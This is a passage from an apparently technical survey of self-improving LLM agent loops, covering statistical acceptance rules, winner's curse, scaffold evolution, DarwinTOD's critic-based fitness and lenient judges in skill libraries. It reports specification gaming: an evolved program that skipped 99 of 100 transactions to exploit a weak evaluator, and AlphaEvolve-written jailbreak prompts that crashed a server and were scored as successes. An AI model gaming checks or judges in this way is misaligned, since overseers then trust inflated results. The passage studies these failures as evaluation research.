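Several later methods try to control errors over a whole run. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each successive edit a smaller share of one error budget, so the total stays within the limit however many edits follow. Its coding agent also keeps the best solution it has found to a programming task, even if that solution came from a change to the agent that the test rejected. The agent can therefore miss a useful change because the test is strict, but it doesn't lose the solution.

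*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) addresses reuse. The loop receives only a pass or fail result for each candidate, and the method divides the error budget among all possible sequences of these results. If the proposer is deterministic, ten rounds with one candidate each allow at most 1,023 different candidates (one in the first round, two in the second, four in the third and so on). The budget therefore has to cover only a finite number of candidates, but each share is small. If the 5% were divided equally, a candidate would need 25 straight wins to pass under PACE's betting rule.

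*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* notes that many standard procedures for long series of tests assume the tests are independent, which is hard to ensure when an agent learns from earlier results. Its method controls errors across rounds and reached higher final scores than PACE in its experiments. A rule that covers the whole run therefore need not be more conservative than PACE in practice.

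### Correcting the result of a finished search

An acceptance rule determines what a loop keeps. SIREN, the method that *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes, leaves the search alone and corrects what a developer reports afterwards. It works in four steps:

1. The search ends, and the developer freezes a shortlist of its candidates.
2. SIREN takes a pool of items that the search never used and splits it randomly in half.
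3. Scores on one half set a weight for each candidate, with better candidates weighing more. Scores on the other half, averaged with those weights, give the estimate.
4. SIREN repeats the split, ten times in the experiments, and averages the estimates.

To calculate a confidence interval, SIREN works out how much each item contributed to the estimate, both directly and by changing the weights. It then randomly reweights these contributions 2,000 times and measures how much the result varies, without rerunning the search.

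The proof assumes a fixed shortlist and many new items drawn independently from the cases that matter. It also assumes that the weights change smoothly with the scores. Choosing the top scorer violates this last assumption, and in a simulation with near-ties, the intervals covered the right value only 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7 to 96.0% for smooth weights. The guarantee doesn't cover what would happen if the developer reran the whole search.

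The experiments used math and law questions, eleven models and two search methods (random search and DSPy). The table shows how many points three ways of reporting the result differed from the long-run average of SIREN's own weighting rule. Repeated holdout picks the top scorer on one half of the pool and scores it on the other.

| Questions and search | Winner's score on the whole pool | Repeated holdout | SIREN |
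|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

Winner's curse explains only part of these differences. At the setting used, a prompt with 35% accuracy gets only about a tenth more weight than one with 25%, so SIREN's estimate is close to a plain average over the shortlist, which the best prompt should beat. Repeated holdout chooses and scores prompts on different items, yet its estimate is also usually above the reference. The gap between the first two columns, 0.7 to 0.9 points, is a better guide to how much of the winner's score is due to luck. A developer who plans to deploy only the top prompt needs an estimate for that prompt, which SIREN does not give at this setting.

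The winner's curse was larger in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, which resampled stored answers from two small models on three text-classification tasks. It varied the number of prompts from 1 to 100 and the number of items from 20 to 200. On one task, the best of 100 prompts scored 8.8 points higher on the 100 items used to select it than on fresh data. The resampling also predicted the bias of a live evolutionary search on all three tasks.

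Prompts written by an LLM were the most alike. Their effective number, meaning how many independent candidates they behaved like, was only 2 to 4% of their actual number, compared with 14 to 24% for handwritten prompts or paraphrases. Of six ways to report the winner's score, a correction based on the effective number had the lowest average squared error, or tied for it.

### Gains that disappeared

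Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested loops that rewrite an agent's whole scaffold, also called its harness. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The loop evolved the scaffold on 45 tasks and used 10 others to choose the best version. On the remaining 34, the average success rate of three models was the same, 63.2%, with the original and evolved scaffolds.

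Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of severe overfitting, but the apparent gain was small to begin with. When the loop used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score, the single-attempt success rate rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. With 34 test tasks, each worth 2.9 points, the experiment could also have missed a real gain of a few points.

Their other comparison is more damaging to the method. A five-round search gives the agent five chances at each task. The evolving scaffold solved 79.0% of tasks at least once, while five attempts with the original scaffold solved 82.0%. Much of the agent's apparent improvement can therefore come from repeated attempts. When the loop had no test results and relied on the model's own judgement, GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

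*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) audited a different kind of self-improvement, in which Qwen3-8B updates its weights by training on its own answers. It also evaluated an untrained copy the same way, so any apparent change in the copy had to be measurement error. With one answer per problem on 200 math problems, the copy seemed to learn six problems and forget nine. With 128 answers per problem, it seemed to forget one and learn none.

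A common test for new abilities counts the problems that a model never solved in 128 tries before training and solved at least once afterwards. By this test, an untrained copy of the model gained new abilities on 7 of 25 problems. Requiring two successes removed all seven, but a single control comparison can look clean by chance. Over 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, 5.8% of previously unsolved problems still passed the stricter test.

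On 60 competition problems, training on answers that agreed with the model's own majority vote changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points in three runs, so it produced no consistent gain. Training on a stronger model's answers added 13 to 16 points every time, which shows the audit could detect a real improvement.

### Gains that were real but smaller

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search in which an LLM rewrites programs and an automatic evaluation scores them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used it to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve started from an existing design, the attention probe, and tried about 2,500 others.

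The best design had a weighted error of 2.53% on test data, compared with 3.53% for the attention probe. This improvement was smaller than validation errors during the search had suggested. A probe's quality depends partly on the random seed used to train it, and Kramár and colleagues believe that much of the early progress came from lucky seeds. They reduced this noise by training each design several times before scoring it.

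The gain was also narrow. The attention probe missed 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts, while the evolved design missed 5%. The evolved design did worse on known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), missing 11.3% compared with the attention probe's 2.4%. AlphaEvolve's score had included some long-prompt data that the rest of the study used only for testing, so the long-prompt test, where the gain was largest, was not fully independent. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks less weight, the evolved design had an error of 0.96% and the attention probe 0.94%. The two did equally well on ordinary classification tasks with another model.

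Xu and colleagues also found a real gain that concealed losses. Training Qwen3-8B on its own answers that matched the answer key raised accuracy by 5.6 points on 1,163 math problems near the limit of its ability. But the trained model could no longer solve 106 problems that it could solve before, while an untrained model typically seems to lose about eight.

Scaffold evolution did much better in games than on Terminal-Bench. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out the rules by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could rewrite its scaffold and 43.3 when it could only refine its play, with the same budget of actions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2 and 21.1, respectively. Wang and colleagues suggest that these games leave more room for improvement and give more detailed feedback. The agent adapted its scaffold to each game separately, so the gains are real for those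 games but are not evidence that the scaffold would be better for new ones.

### Lucky runs and faulty scorers

A comparison of search methods can depend on which runs were lucky, even if every score is exact. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, 40 times each for 200 iterations. They compared the methods' rankings at different budgets but did not measure gains on held-out cases.

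On a data-transfer planning task, the method EvoX came last when each method had one run and first when each could keep the best of 40. The best way to divide a budget into runs also differed between methods. On another task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Published work commonly ranks methods on one run each, and such a ranking may not hold for a developer with a different budget.

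The largest gain, on a task that rewards completing 100 transactions quickly, was false. A third method, AdaEvolve, scored 21,277, more than four times the best score of either rival, with a program that scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice but not that all of them appeared. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs exploited this gap in the check. Keeping the best of ten runs would have had a 44% chance of selecting one of those two, and keeping the best of all 40 would have been certain to.

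Kramár and colleagues found a similar fault when they used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks. Some of its prompts were so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluation counted the missing replies as successes. The researchers then changed the evaluation to count missing replies as failures.

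## How a peer-critique loop scores and rewrites its strategies

In the loops examined so far, a program could grade almost every answer. *DarwinTOD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a dialogue system for tasks such as booking a table or finding a train, relies partly on the opinions of LLMs instead. Four LLM agents handle each conversation and comment on one another's work. The system uses these comments to help decide which written strategies to keep and how to rewrite them. The loop is designed to run without human intervention.

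The main benchmark is MultiWOZ, a set of 10,438 written conversations in which one person asks for help with a trip to Cambridge and another plays the assistant. The system evolves on 8,438 of these conversations and is tested on another 1,000.

### One conversation, four agents

In one of the examples that Zhang and colleagues give, the user begins by asking for recommended places in the east of town. The agents then act in turn:

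1. The state tracker records what the user wants, here an attraction in the east.
2. The policy agent comments on that record if it sees a problem, then decides what to do next. It could search the database, but it chooses to ask the user for a type.
3. The language generator comments on the decision, then writes the reply. It objects that "type" could refer to anything, and asks whether the user would like a museum, a park or something else.
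4. The user simulator, which knows the user's goal, comments on the reply.

Each agent follows a written strategy that the system picks from a shared bank. In the main experiments, one LLM plays all four roles, so an agent and its critic probably have the same blind spots.

The language generator's objection was reasonable, but it seems to have missed a bigger problem. The user had no preferred type to give, because the goal was to find an attraction in the east and learn its type and postcode. The language generator couldn't have known this because it can't see the goal. After the conversation, an LLM that does see the goal rewrote the policy agent's strategy. The new version names the subject of every question, as the language generator wanted. It also makes the needless question part of the strategy, by including an example in which the assistant answers a request for places in the east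 by asking for the type.

The loop can't easily detect such a mistake from the user's reaction. In the main experiments, the user simulator only comments. The user's next message comes from the dataset and was written by a person replying to a different assistant.

### Creating, rewriting, merging and pruning

After each conversation the system stores the transcript with all the comments and updates the bank in four ways:

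- **Creation:** When a new domain such as trains comes up, an LLM writes ten strategies for each agent, knowing only the domain's name and the agent's role. For a new combination of domains, it merges one randomly chosen strategy from each.
- **Mutation:** If a strategy played a part in a failed conversation or drew a negative comment, an LLM reads the goal, the transcript and the comments. In a single response, it rates the strategy as helpful (1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1) and writes a replacement.
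- **Merging:** An LLM combines strategies whose texts have a similarity above 0.8, on a scale where identical texts score 1.
- **Pruning:** The system discards the strategies with the lowest fitness and keeps at most ten per domain.

Zhang and colleagues trace one policy strategy for trains and restaurants through 201 generations. It began as advice to a developer about building a hierarchy of modules, including one for ordering meals on a train. By the tenth generation it included an instruction for the agent not to ask how many people were travelling until the user wanted to book. The last version has five principles and three examples, and its text is far more useful than the original.

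It also tells the agent to use "the full user goal context", which isn't in the policy agent's prompt. The LLM that rewrites strategies does receive the goal, which probably explains how the instruction got there. Nothing in the loop checks whether an agent can follow its strategy.

### The fitness score

The fitness of a strategy is

fitness = (positives − negatives) / (uses + 0.01) + 0.3 × g

The positives and negatives are counts of feedback, which depend on the critics' comments and on whether the conversation achieved its task. The formula doesn't specify how much each contributes. The last term depends on the strategy's generation number, which rises by one with every rewrite. The system rescales generation numbers so that g runs from 0 for the lowest in the bank to 1 for the highest.

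An agent chooses among the strategies for its domain at random, with probabilities proportional to

exp(fitness / τ)

where τ, the temperature, is normally 1. A lower temperature favours the top strategies more strongly.

Suppose one strategy has two positives in two uses, and another has 80 positives and 20 negatives in 100 uses. If we ignore the generation term and the 0.01 that only prevents division by zero, the first has a fitness of 1.0 and the second 0.6. The system chooses the first about 1.5 times as often, since exp(0.4) is 1.49. But two positives are weak evidence, because a strategy that gets positive feedback only half the time, and so has a true fitness of 0, still has a one-in-four chance of getting positive feedback on both of its first two uses. The formula doesn't correct for this by shrinking the scores of little-tested strategies towards the average.

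Further use tends to correct an overrated strategy's fitness. If half of the feedback from its next 18 uses is negative, its fitness falls from 1.0 to 0.1. An underrated strategy has fewer chances to recover. After negative feedback on both of its first two uses, its fitness is −1.0, so the system chooses it a fifth as often as the strategy with a fitness of 0.6 and may prune it before it gets enough positive feedback.

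*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that this asymmetry is general. A procedure that favours options with high averages so far will retest the lucky ones, and their averages will fall. It retests unlucky options less, so their averages tend to stay too low. The recorded averages are therefore too low on the whole, although the current leader may be overrated.

DarwinTOD creates ten strategies per agent in each new domain and keeps at most ten per domain. It is unclear how often it prunes a good strategy, because the amount of pruning depends on whether the agents share that limit. Mutation is probably the greater risk, because a single negative comment is enough to replace a good strategy.

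Zhang and colleagues call the generation term an age penalty, meant to stop the search from settling on old strategies. At its full value of 0.3, it raises a strategy's score as much as changing 15 of 100 uses from negative to positive would. Because failures trigger rewrites, a line of strategies that often fails goes through generations faster and gets more of this bonus.

### Inherited scores

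A rewritten strategy replaces its parent in the bank and inherits its feedback counts, so its fitness at first reflects how well the parent's text performed. The table shows the effect on fitness, leaving out the generation term, when a poor rewrite replaces a parent that has 80 positives and 20 negatives, and when an excellent rewrite replaces one that has 20 positives and 80 negatives.

| Uses of the new text | Poor rewrite (true fitness −0.2) | Excellent rewrite (true fitness 0.8) |
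|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 20 | 0.47 | −0.37 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Even after 100 uses the poor rewrite has the higher fitness.

In practice few texts would last that long. If a fifth of a strategy's uses bring negative feedback, and each triggers a rewrite, a text lasts about five uses on average. A record of 80 positives and 20 negatives would then cover about twenty successive texts. With Qwen3-8B, the policy strategies in the final bank had an average generation number of 206. Their fitness reflects a line of descent more than the current text. This matters for Zhang and colleagues' argument that averaging over many uses makes the loop robust to bad critiques.

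A parent's score is a reasonable first guess for a similar offspring, and evolutionary algorithms have used inherited scores since 1995 to save evaluations. The first versions gave an offspring the average fitness of its parents, sometimes weighted by its similarity to each (Pelikan and Sastry, 2004, *Fitness inheritance in the Bayesian optimization algorithm*). *Efficiency Enhancement of Probabilistic Model Building Genetic Algorithms* describes the usual method, which scores the whole initial population and then lets only some of the offspring inherit. *Efficiency Enhancement of Genetic Algorithms via Building-Block-Wise Fitness Estimation* cites an analysis that predicted a modest speed-up of at most 30%, reached when half of the offspring inherit. In DarwinTOD, by contrast, every rewrite inherits its score, and new feedback dilutes the old only gradually.

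A merged strategy receives the average of its sources' counts. Merging the two strategies from the earlier example gives 41 positives and 10 negatives in 51 uses, a fitness of 0.61. This is below the sources' average fitness of 0.8, although Zhang and colleagues state that a merged strategy's fitness is at least the average of its sources.

The standard system accepts rewrites without testing them. Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant that reran the failed conversation and kept the new strategy only if it did better than the old one. This raised the main benchmark score from 117.3 to 118.9 but made the system about eleven times slower. The small gain suggests that accepting untested rewrites does limited damage on this benchmark. However, the check used only the failed conversation, so a rewrite could pass by suiting that conversation alone.

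### Benchmark results

The main benchmark score is the average of Inform and Success, plus BLEU. Inform is the percentage of conversations in which the system offers a suitable place or train. Success is the percentage in which it also provides everything else the user asked for. BLEU measures how closely the system's wording matches the human assistant's. The table gives results on the original version of MultiWOZ, including those of AgentTOD, the best earlier system.

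| System and model | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTOD, Llama3-8B | 94.8 | 87.2 | 22.0 | 113.0 |
| DarwinTOD, Llama3-8B | 96.9 | 89.1 | 21.8 | 114.9 |
| DarwinTOD, Qwen3-8B | 98.3 | 92.9 | 21.7 | 117.3 |
| DarwinTOD, GPT-5.1 | 99.1 | 96.2 | 22.9 | 120.6 |

With the same model, DarwinTOD beats AgentTOD by 1.9 points. Its larger leads in the other rows also reflect the choice of model.

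Zhang and colleagues then removed or changed one part of the system at a time, using Qwen3-8B.

| Change | Combined score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 117.3 | |
| No evolution | 92.3 | −25.1 |
| One agent in place of the separate agents | 95.5 | −21.8 |
| No peer critique | 99.0 | −18.3 |
| No pruning | 109.5 | −7.8 |
| No merging | 110.9 | −6.4 |
| Random choice of strategies | 111.8 | −5.5 |

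In the version without evolution, each agent followed one general, human-written strategy. The 25.1 points therefore measure the combined benefit of having many strategies, tailoring them to each domain and rewriting them. When peer critique was removed, evolution relied only on whether each conversation succeeded, and the system still scored 6.8 points more than the version without evolution.

The 18.3-point loss is strong evidence that the critics help overall, but not that their ratings are accurate, since a critic could be a poor judge of which strategy is better and still make useful suggestions. A critic's comment can improve the reply in the same turn, trigger a rewrite, guide the LLM that does the rewriting, and affect the fitness score. The experiment removed all of these effects at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

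The random-choice result supports this reading. Choosing strategies without regard to fitness lowered performance by only 5.5 points, although pruning still depended on fitness. Most of the gain thus seems to come from the content of the rewrites, not from choosing among them by score. If so, a critic's mistakes could do more harm through its written comments than through the fitness counts.

The tables give no measure of variation between runs, so small differences between these results may be due to chance. A temperature of 3 scored 109.9, two points below random choice, although choices at that temperature are almost random and the score should fall between those for random choice and the normal temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the system would choose the strategy with two positives about 55 times as often as the well-tested one. That temperature scored 110.2, so relying heavily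 on fitness was no better than choosing at random. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the search settling too early on a few strategies, and favouring lucky, little-tested strategies could have the same effect.

### Which measures are independent of the critics

Inform and Success are computed from the dataset's goals and annotations, and BLEU from the human assistant's replies, so the critics have no part in these benchmark scores. If only the critics' ratings of DarwinTOD had improved, the benchmark scores would not have risen by 25 points. The label on the conversation in the first example suggests that it belongs to the test set, although the system is supposed to evolve on training conversations. The example may have been a separate demonstration.

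Task success also counts toward DarwinTOD's fitness score, so DarwinTOD does not test critics working alone. Task success is close to what the benchmark measures, and including it may compensate for the critics' errors. The rewriting LLM is also told the user's goal and whether the conversation succeeded. A loop that evolves a strategy for something harder to check, such as tact, would lack these signals.

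### Fitness and benchmark scores over time

In DarwinTOD, the benchmark score rose along with fitness, so the search wasn't making its agents worse while raising its own score. With Qwen3-8B, average fitness rose from −0.60 before training to 1.23 after a tenth of the training conversations, then climbed slowly to 1.60 and ended at 1.55. The combined benchmark score improved throughout training for every model, fastest at the start. In separate runs limited to 10% and 20% of the training data, it reached 107.2 and 108.0, compared with 117.3 for the full set.

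The two curves move in the same direction, but they have different units, so comparing them can't show how much the fitness score overstates the improvement. The fitness curve is also hard to reconcile with the formula. A strategy with no feedback should have a fitness between 0 and 0.3, not −0.60. The maximum should be 1.3 if each use brings at most one positive, so either some uses count more than once or the plotted values are on another scale.

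The number of rewrites is also an ambiguous measure. The policy agent's final strategies had an average generation number of 206, compared with 83 for the state tracker's and 13 for the language generator's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that evolution concentrates on the most important agent. But negative comments trigger rewrites, and each agent has a different critic, so the policy agent's critic may just give more negative comments.

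### The user studies

In the first study, ten people experienced in evaluating dialogue systems each held 30 conversations with a GPT-5.1 version that had already evolved on the benchmark and kept evolving. Zhang and colleagues compared the first half of each person's conversations with the second. In the second study, an LLM played the user in 500 conversations.

| Users | Success (%) | Turns | Satisfaction (0–5) |
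|---|---|---|---|
| People, first half | 89.1 | 11.9 | 4.01 |
| People, second half | 92.6 | 9.4 | 4.30 |
| LLM, first half | 87.6 | 12.1 | 3.88 |
| LLM, second half | 92.0 | 9.9 | 4.18 |

People checked whether the conversations in the first study had achieved their goals, so this result doesn't depend on the critics. But the gain of 3.5 points is about five conversations out of 150, roughly equal to its standard error. The study also had no comparison group using a version that had stopped evolving. Later conversations may have been shorter because the participants learned to use the system more efficiently.

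The second study's similar results are useful because an LLM played the user, and it doesn't learn in this way. But that LLM was the user simulator, which is also one of the critics, so a strategy that suits the simulator's habits could do better in this study without serving people better.

In a third study, ten specialists rated strategies for qualities such as effectiveness, safety and clarity, without knowing which model had produced them. The evolved strategies received high marks, especially for safety. They all came from each model's 100 highest-fitness strategies, so the ratings can't show whether high-fitness strategies are better than low-fitness ones.

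### No test of the critics themselves

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the critiques are accurate, either in the main experiments or in the appendices. They did not compare the agents' comments with human judgements of the same outputs, or give a critic a deliberate bias, such as a preference for long replies, to see whether the strategies would evolve to suit it.

The closest experiment added an LLM arbiter, which compared each criticised output with the critique and decided what to use. The success rate rose from 92.9% to 96.5%, but the system took almost five times as long to respond. The gain suggests the standard system leaves some mistakes uncorrected, but we can't tell from it which mistakes were in the outputs and which were in the critiques. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the arbiter rejected a critique, or whether it was right to do so.

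Another experiment kept the smaller models as agents and critics but used GPT-5.1 to evolve the strategies. The combined score rose by 1.4 to 1.7 points for the three models tested. So a stronger LLM can make somewhat better use of the same critics' comments, possibly by ignoring some of the bad ones.

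## Why more critiques do not remove a critic's bias

DarwinTOD's critics are LLMs and sometimes make mistakes. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues argue that a few mistaken critiques have little effect, because a strategy's fitness averages its feedback over many conversations, and that selection and pruning then favour the strategies that do well in the long run. They conclude that the strategies genuinely improve even if critiques are occasionally biased.

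The argument treats each critique as true quality plus an error. In simplified form, the average feedback after N uses is

average feedback = true quality + noise/√N + bias

The noise term approaches zero as the number of critiques, N, grows, but the bias term does not. Zhang and colleagues include the bias in their formula, but their conclusion doesn't address it. Averaging cancels occasional errors in both directions, but if a critic marks down short replies in every conversation, their average score will still be too low.

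The formula has the same bias term for every strategy. Such a bias would be harmless, because adding a constant to every fitness multiplies each exp(fitness/τ) by the same factor. DarwinTOD would therefore choose strategies with the same probabilities and prune them in the same order.

A bias that differs between strategies can change which one DarwinTOD favors. Suppose accurate critics would give one strategy a fitness of 0.6 and another 0.4, but the actual critics raise the second score to 0.8 because of that strategy's wordy style. DarwinTOD would then choose the worse strategy about 1.2 times as often as the better one, and more conversations would not change that.

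The appendix also argues that average fitness tends to rise from one generation to the next:

expected next fitness ≥ current fitness + p·μ − noise

Here p is the share of strategies that failed or received a negative comment, and μ is the average gain in fitness from rewriting one. Both sides of the inequality are measured in fitness, which depends partly on the critics' assessments. A rewrite that improves those assessments without helping users raises μ as much as a real improvement does, so the inequality can hold while true quality stays the same or falls.

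The argument that p·μ eventually outweighs the noise is also incomplete. Because p falls over time, μ must grow or the noise must shrink fast enough to compensate. Zhang and colleagues support this with observations from their runs but do not prove it.

### Adding bias to the model of noisy scores

The earlier model of noisy scores assumed an unbiased judge. Now suppose that judge bias varies between candidates with a standard deviation of b, independently of their quality. If the judge scores each candidate n times, the reliability of the average is

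reliability = s² / (s² + b² + e²/n)

Only the noise term has n in it. The table uses the earlier values of 2 points for s and 4 points for e.

| Critiques per candidate | Reliability without bias | Reliability with b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With a single critique, the bias hardly matters because the noise is much larger. At four critiques, noise and bias contribute equally to the error, and beyond that most of the error is bias. With unlimited critiques, the score would be perfectly reproducible, but the highest-scoring of 16 versions would lead the average by 5.0 points in score and only 2.5 in quality. With an unbiased judge, the selected version would be 3.5 points better than average in quality.

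The biased judge still helps the search in this example because its bias is unrelated to quality. If the judge favours a trait common in weak candidates, averaging more critiques can make the selected version worse. Suppose b is 4 points and the correlation between bias and quality is −0.8. With one critique per version, the best-scoring of 16 versions is 0.9 points worse than the average version. With sixteen critiques per version, it is 1.5 points worse, because averaging reduces the noise that had limited the damage by making the choice more random.

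In *EvoSpatial* (2026), agents build a library of spatial-reasoning skills, managed partly by an LLM judge. The judge repeated its own verdicts 91.3% of the time and agreed with people in 85.3% of cases. If all of its disagreements with people were random, it would repeat itself only about 75% of the time. Most of its error therefore seems to be persistent bias, although people may have been wrong in some of the disagreements.

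### When leniency keeps a bad skill

DarwinTOD prunes by rank, but other systems remove a skill when its failure rate exceeds a fixed limit. With such a rule, even a bias that treats every skill alike can matter. Suppose the limit is an observed failure rate of 40%, and a skill really fails 60% of the time. If the judge passes a fraction f of the failures, then

observed failure rate = 0.6 × (1 − f)

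This is 40% when f is one third, so a judge that passes more than a third of failures will keep the skill in the long run. More generally, a skill with a true failure rate of F survives a limit of T if f is greater than 1 − T/F.

The table shows the chance that the observed failure rate exceeds the limit after a given number of trials, for one judge on each side of the threshold.

| Trials | Judge passes 25% of failures | Judge passes 45% of failures |
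|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59% | 18% |
| 100 | 82% | 6% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | under 1% |

With the more lenient judge, the library's best chance of removing the bad skill is an unlucky early run, and that chance disappears as more data comes in. This can happen even if the judge overlooks different failures at random each time, as long as its errors mostly go in one direction.

If a judge passes the same fraction of every skill's failures, the ranking of the skills stays the same. But the fraction will probably differ between skills when some failures are easier to spot than others. Suppose one version of the booking assistant fails 30% of the time, mostly by getting the date visibly wrong, and the judge notices 90% of these failures. Another version fails 50% of the time, mostly by confirming tables that the restaurant's system never accepted, and the judge notices half of these failures. The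 observed failure rates are 27% and 25%, so the worse version ranks higher and pruning by rank would remove the better one.

Lenient critics would also trigger fewer rewrites in DarwinTOD, although its separate check of task success can catch failures that they overlook.

Real judges tend to be lenient. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. A few were strict, but most accepted many failures. Two-thirds of all errors were incomplete tasks marked as complete, and this was the most common error for every judge.

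### Removing bad skills when tests decide

*Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than DarwinTOD, studied how much managing a library's skills helps when program tests decide the outcome. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote short Python programs for 100 tasks, 60 to learn from and 40 for evaluation. It had failed each task at least once in five earlier attempts.

Their system, Ratchet, works in rounds. A critic labels each failure on the learning tasks by its pattern, and an LLM writes a new skill when at least three failures share a pattern. For each task, another LLM call chooses one skill or none. The system retires a skill after at least 100 uses if

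(successes − failures) / uses ≤ −0.10

which means that at least 55% of its uses failed. The library also has a cap of 50 skills. When a new skill would exceed the cap, the lowest-scoring one has to go.

The table shows the standard system and four of the eight variants, averaged over three runs. The change is the average accuracy in the last ten of 100 rounds minus the average in the first ten.

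| Version | Accuracy in first round (%) | Change (points) | Skills at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.8 | +32.8 | 50 |
| Skills written but never used | 28.3 | +0.2 | 42 |
| No guidance on writing skills | 20.0 | +18.7 | 50 |
| Cap of 100 | 29.2 | +31.7 | 100 |
| Retirement after 20 uses, at 50% failures | 30.0 | −1.9 | 2 |

The skills clearly helped. The evaluation tasks were not strictly held out, because the system would restore an earlier library if accuracy on them fell for a long time, but this could hardly explain a 33-point gain.

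It is less clear how much of the gain came from retirement. Zhang, Cui and colleagues regard retirement as essential, but they tested no variant that removed only retirement. The last row shows that retiring skills too quickly can empty a library and remove almost all the benefit. The 1.9-point fall is too small to show that the two remaining skills did harm.

*Ratchet* (2026), a longer paper by the same group, adds a test on real software repairs. Accuracy started at 65% and peaked at 87% within 20 rounds. A peak includes some luck, and on the Python tasks even the variant that never used its skills peaked nine points above its first round. In *Selm* (2026), an agent learned to edit spreadsheets. Adding five skills left its accuracy at 17.5%. In the next stage, the system downvoted four skills and added two, and accuracy rose to 30.0%. Because both changes happened in the same stage, we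 can't tell how much of the rise came from the downvotes.

*Ratchet* also presents a theorem that limits how far accuracy can fall below its level without skills. With the standard settings the limit is 35 points, which is no constraint on the Python tasks, because accuracy there was only about 26% without skills. The theorem assumes that the retirement score is an unbiased estimate of a skill's contribution, meaning how much the skill changes the chance of success.

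This assumption fails even with perfect tests, because the score depends only on how often the agent succeeds with the skill, not on how often it would have succeeded without it. On tasks of average difficulty in the Python set, a skill that raised the success rate from 26% to 44% would score −0.12, and the system would retire it. In the software repairs, a skill that lowered the success rate from 65% to 50% would score zero, and the system would keep it.

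Comparing runs with and without a skill avoids this error but can introduce another. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) wanted to retire skills that a model no longer needs. They examined a rule that retires a skill when having it changes the score by less than 10 points. In their data, the model scored full marks on 82 tasks with or without the skill, and zero on 18 tasks either way. The rule retires all 100 skills, although the model still can't do the 18 tasks. They prove that more runs only make such verdicts more certain. They instead test the model without the skill and retire the skill if the model scores at least 80%. Retiring the 18 skills would not be a mistake if the goal were only to drop skills that don't help.

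### The same kind of library with a lenient judge

In *The Blind Curator* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues examined how a judge's mistakes affect retirement. They tested this mainly on report writing, which has no reference answers, and checked the results on code generation. They started with a deterministic reward, which always gives the same output the same verdict, and corrupted some of the verdicts, so any change in the library's behaviour was due to the added errors.

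Retirement still worked when errors were equally common in both directions. Once false passes (failures that the judge marks as successes) became common enough, retirement abruptly stopped working, and no amount of further data restored it.

The leniency formula explains why there is such a threshold. Under Ratchet's limit of 55% failures, a bad skill survives in the long run if the judge passes more than the following share of its failures:

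| True failure rate of the skill | Share of failures passed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 100% | 45% |

False failures, which are successes that the judge marks as failures, partly cancel false passes. Suppose a skill fails 80% of the time. A judge that misjudges 35% of failures and 35% of successes would report a failure rate of 59%, enough to retire the skill. A judge that passes 35% of failures but never fails a success would report 52%, too low to retire it. The second judge keeps the failing skill even though it makes fewer mistakes overall, 28% against 35%, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a judge can manage a library.

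Zhang, Cui and colleagues found that retirement stopped working across domains and failure rates, except with graders that almost never passed a failure. The table suggests that even occasional false passes matter because they save skills slightly over the limit from retirement, and many bad skills are probably that close. It also suggests that a low false-pass rate does limited damage under this rule. A judge that passed 8% of failures would save only skills with failure rates between 55% and about 60%.

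The total number of skills removed from the library can hide the problem, because a full library drops its lowest-scoring skill whenever a new one arrives, even if none ever meets the condition for retirement. Zhang, Cui and colleagues had to count the two kinds of removal separately to see that retirement had stopped.

The quality of the agent's work fell only where the false passes also cut off the supply of new skills. Ratchet creates new skills from failures, so a judge that hides failures also hides the need for a skill. If a pattern occurs exactly three times and the judge passes 40% of failures, there is only a 22% chance that all three remain visible. Quality held steady where new skills kept coming. The cap probably helped by removing some bad skills, and a system like Ratchet can also decline to use a skill that doesn't fit the task.

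A library with retirement disabled can therefore perform well for some time, but it cannot remove a skill that later becomes harmful. *SkillForge* (2026) reports that when the model improves through training, skills that were once useful begin to interfere, most often because their procedures are too rigid. SkillForge retires skills according to task outcomes, and a judge that overlooked the failures these skills cause would leave them in place.

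Average quality does not reveal this weakness, so Zhang, Cui and colleagues propose that the operator audit the judge before deployment by planting known defects and checking whether the judge catches them. For example, if a judge passed 30 out of 100 planted failures and was equally lenient towards real ones, Ratchet's rule would keep skills that fail up to about 79% of the time.

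## When a judge without an answer key can tell right from wrong

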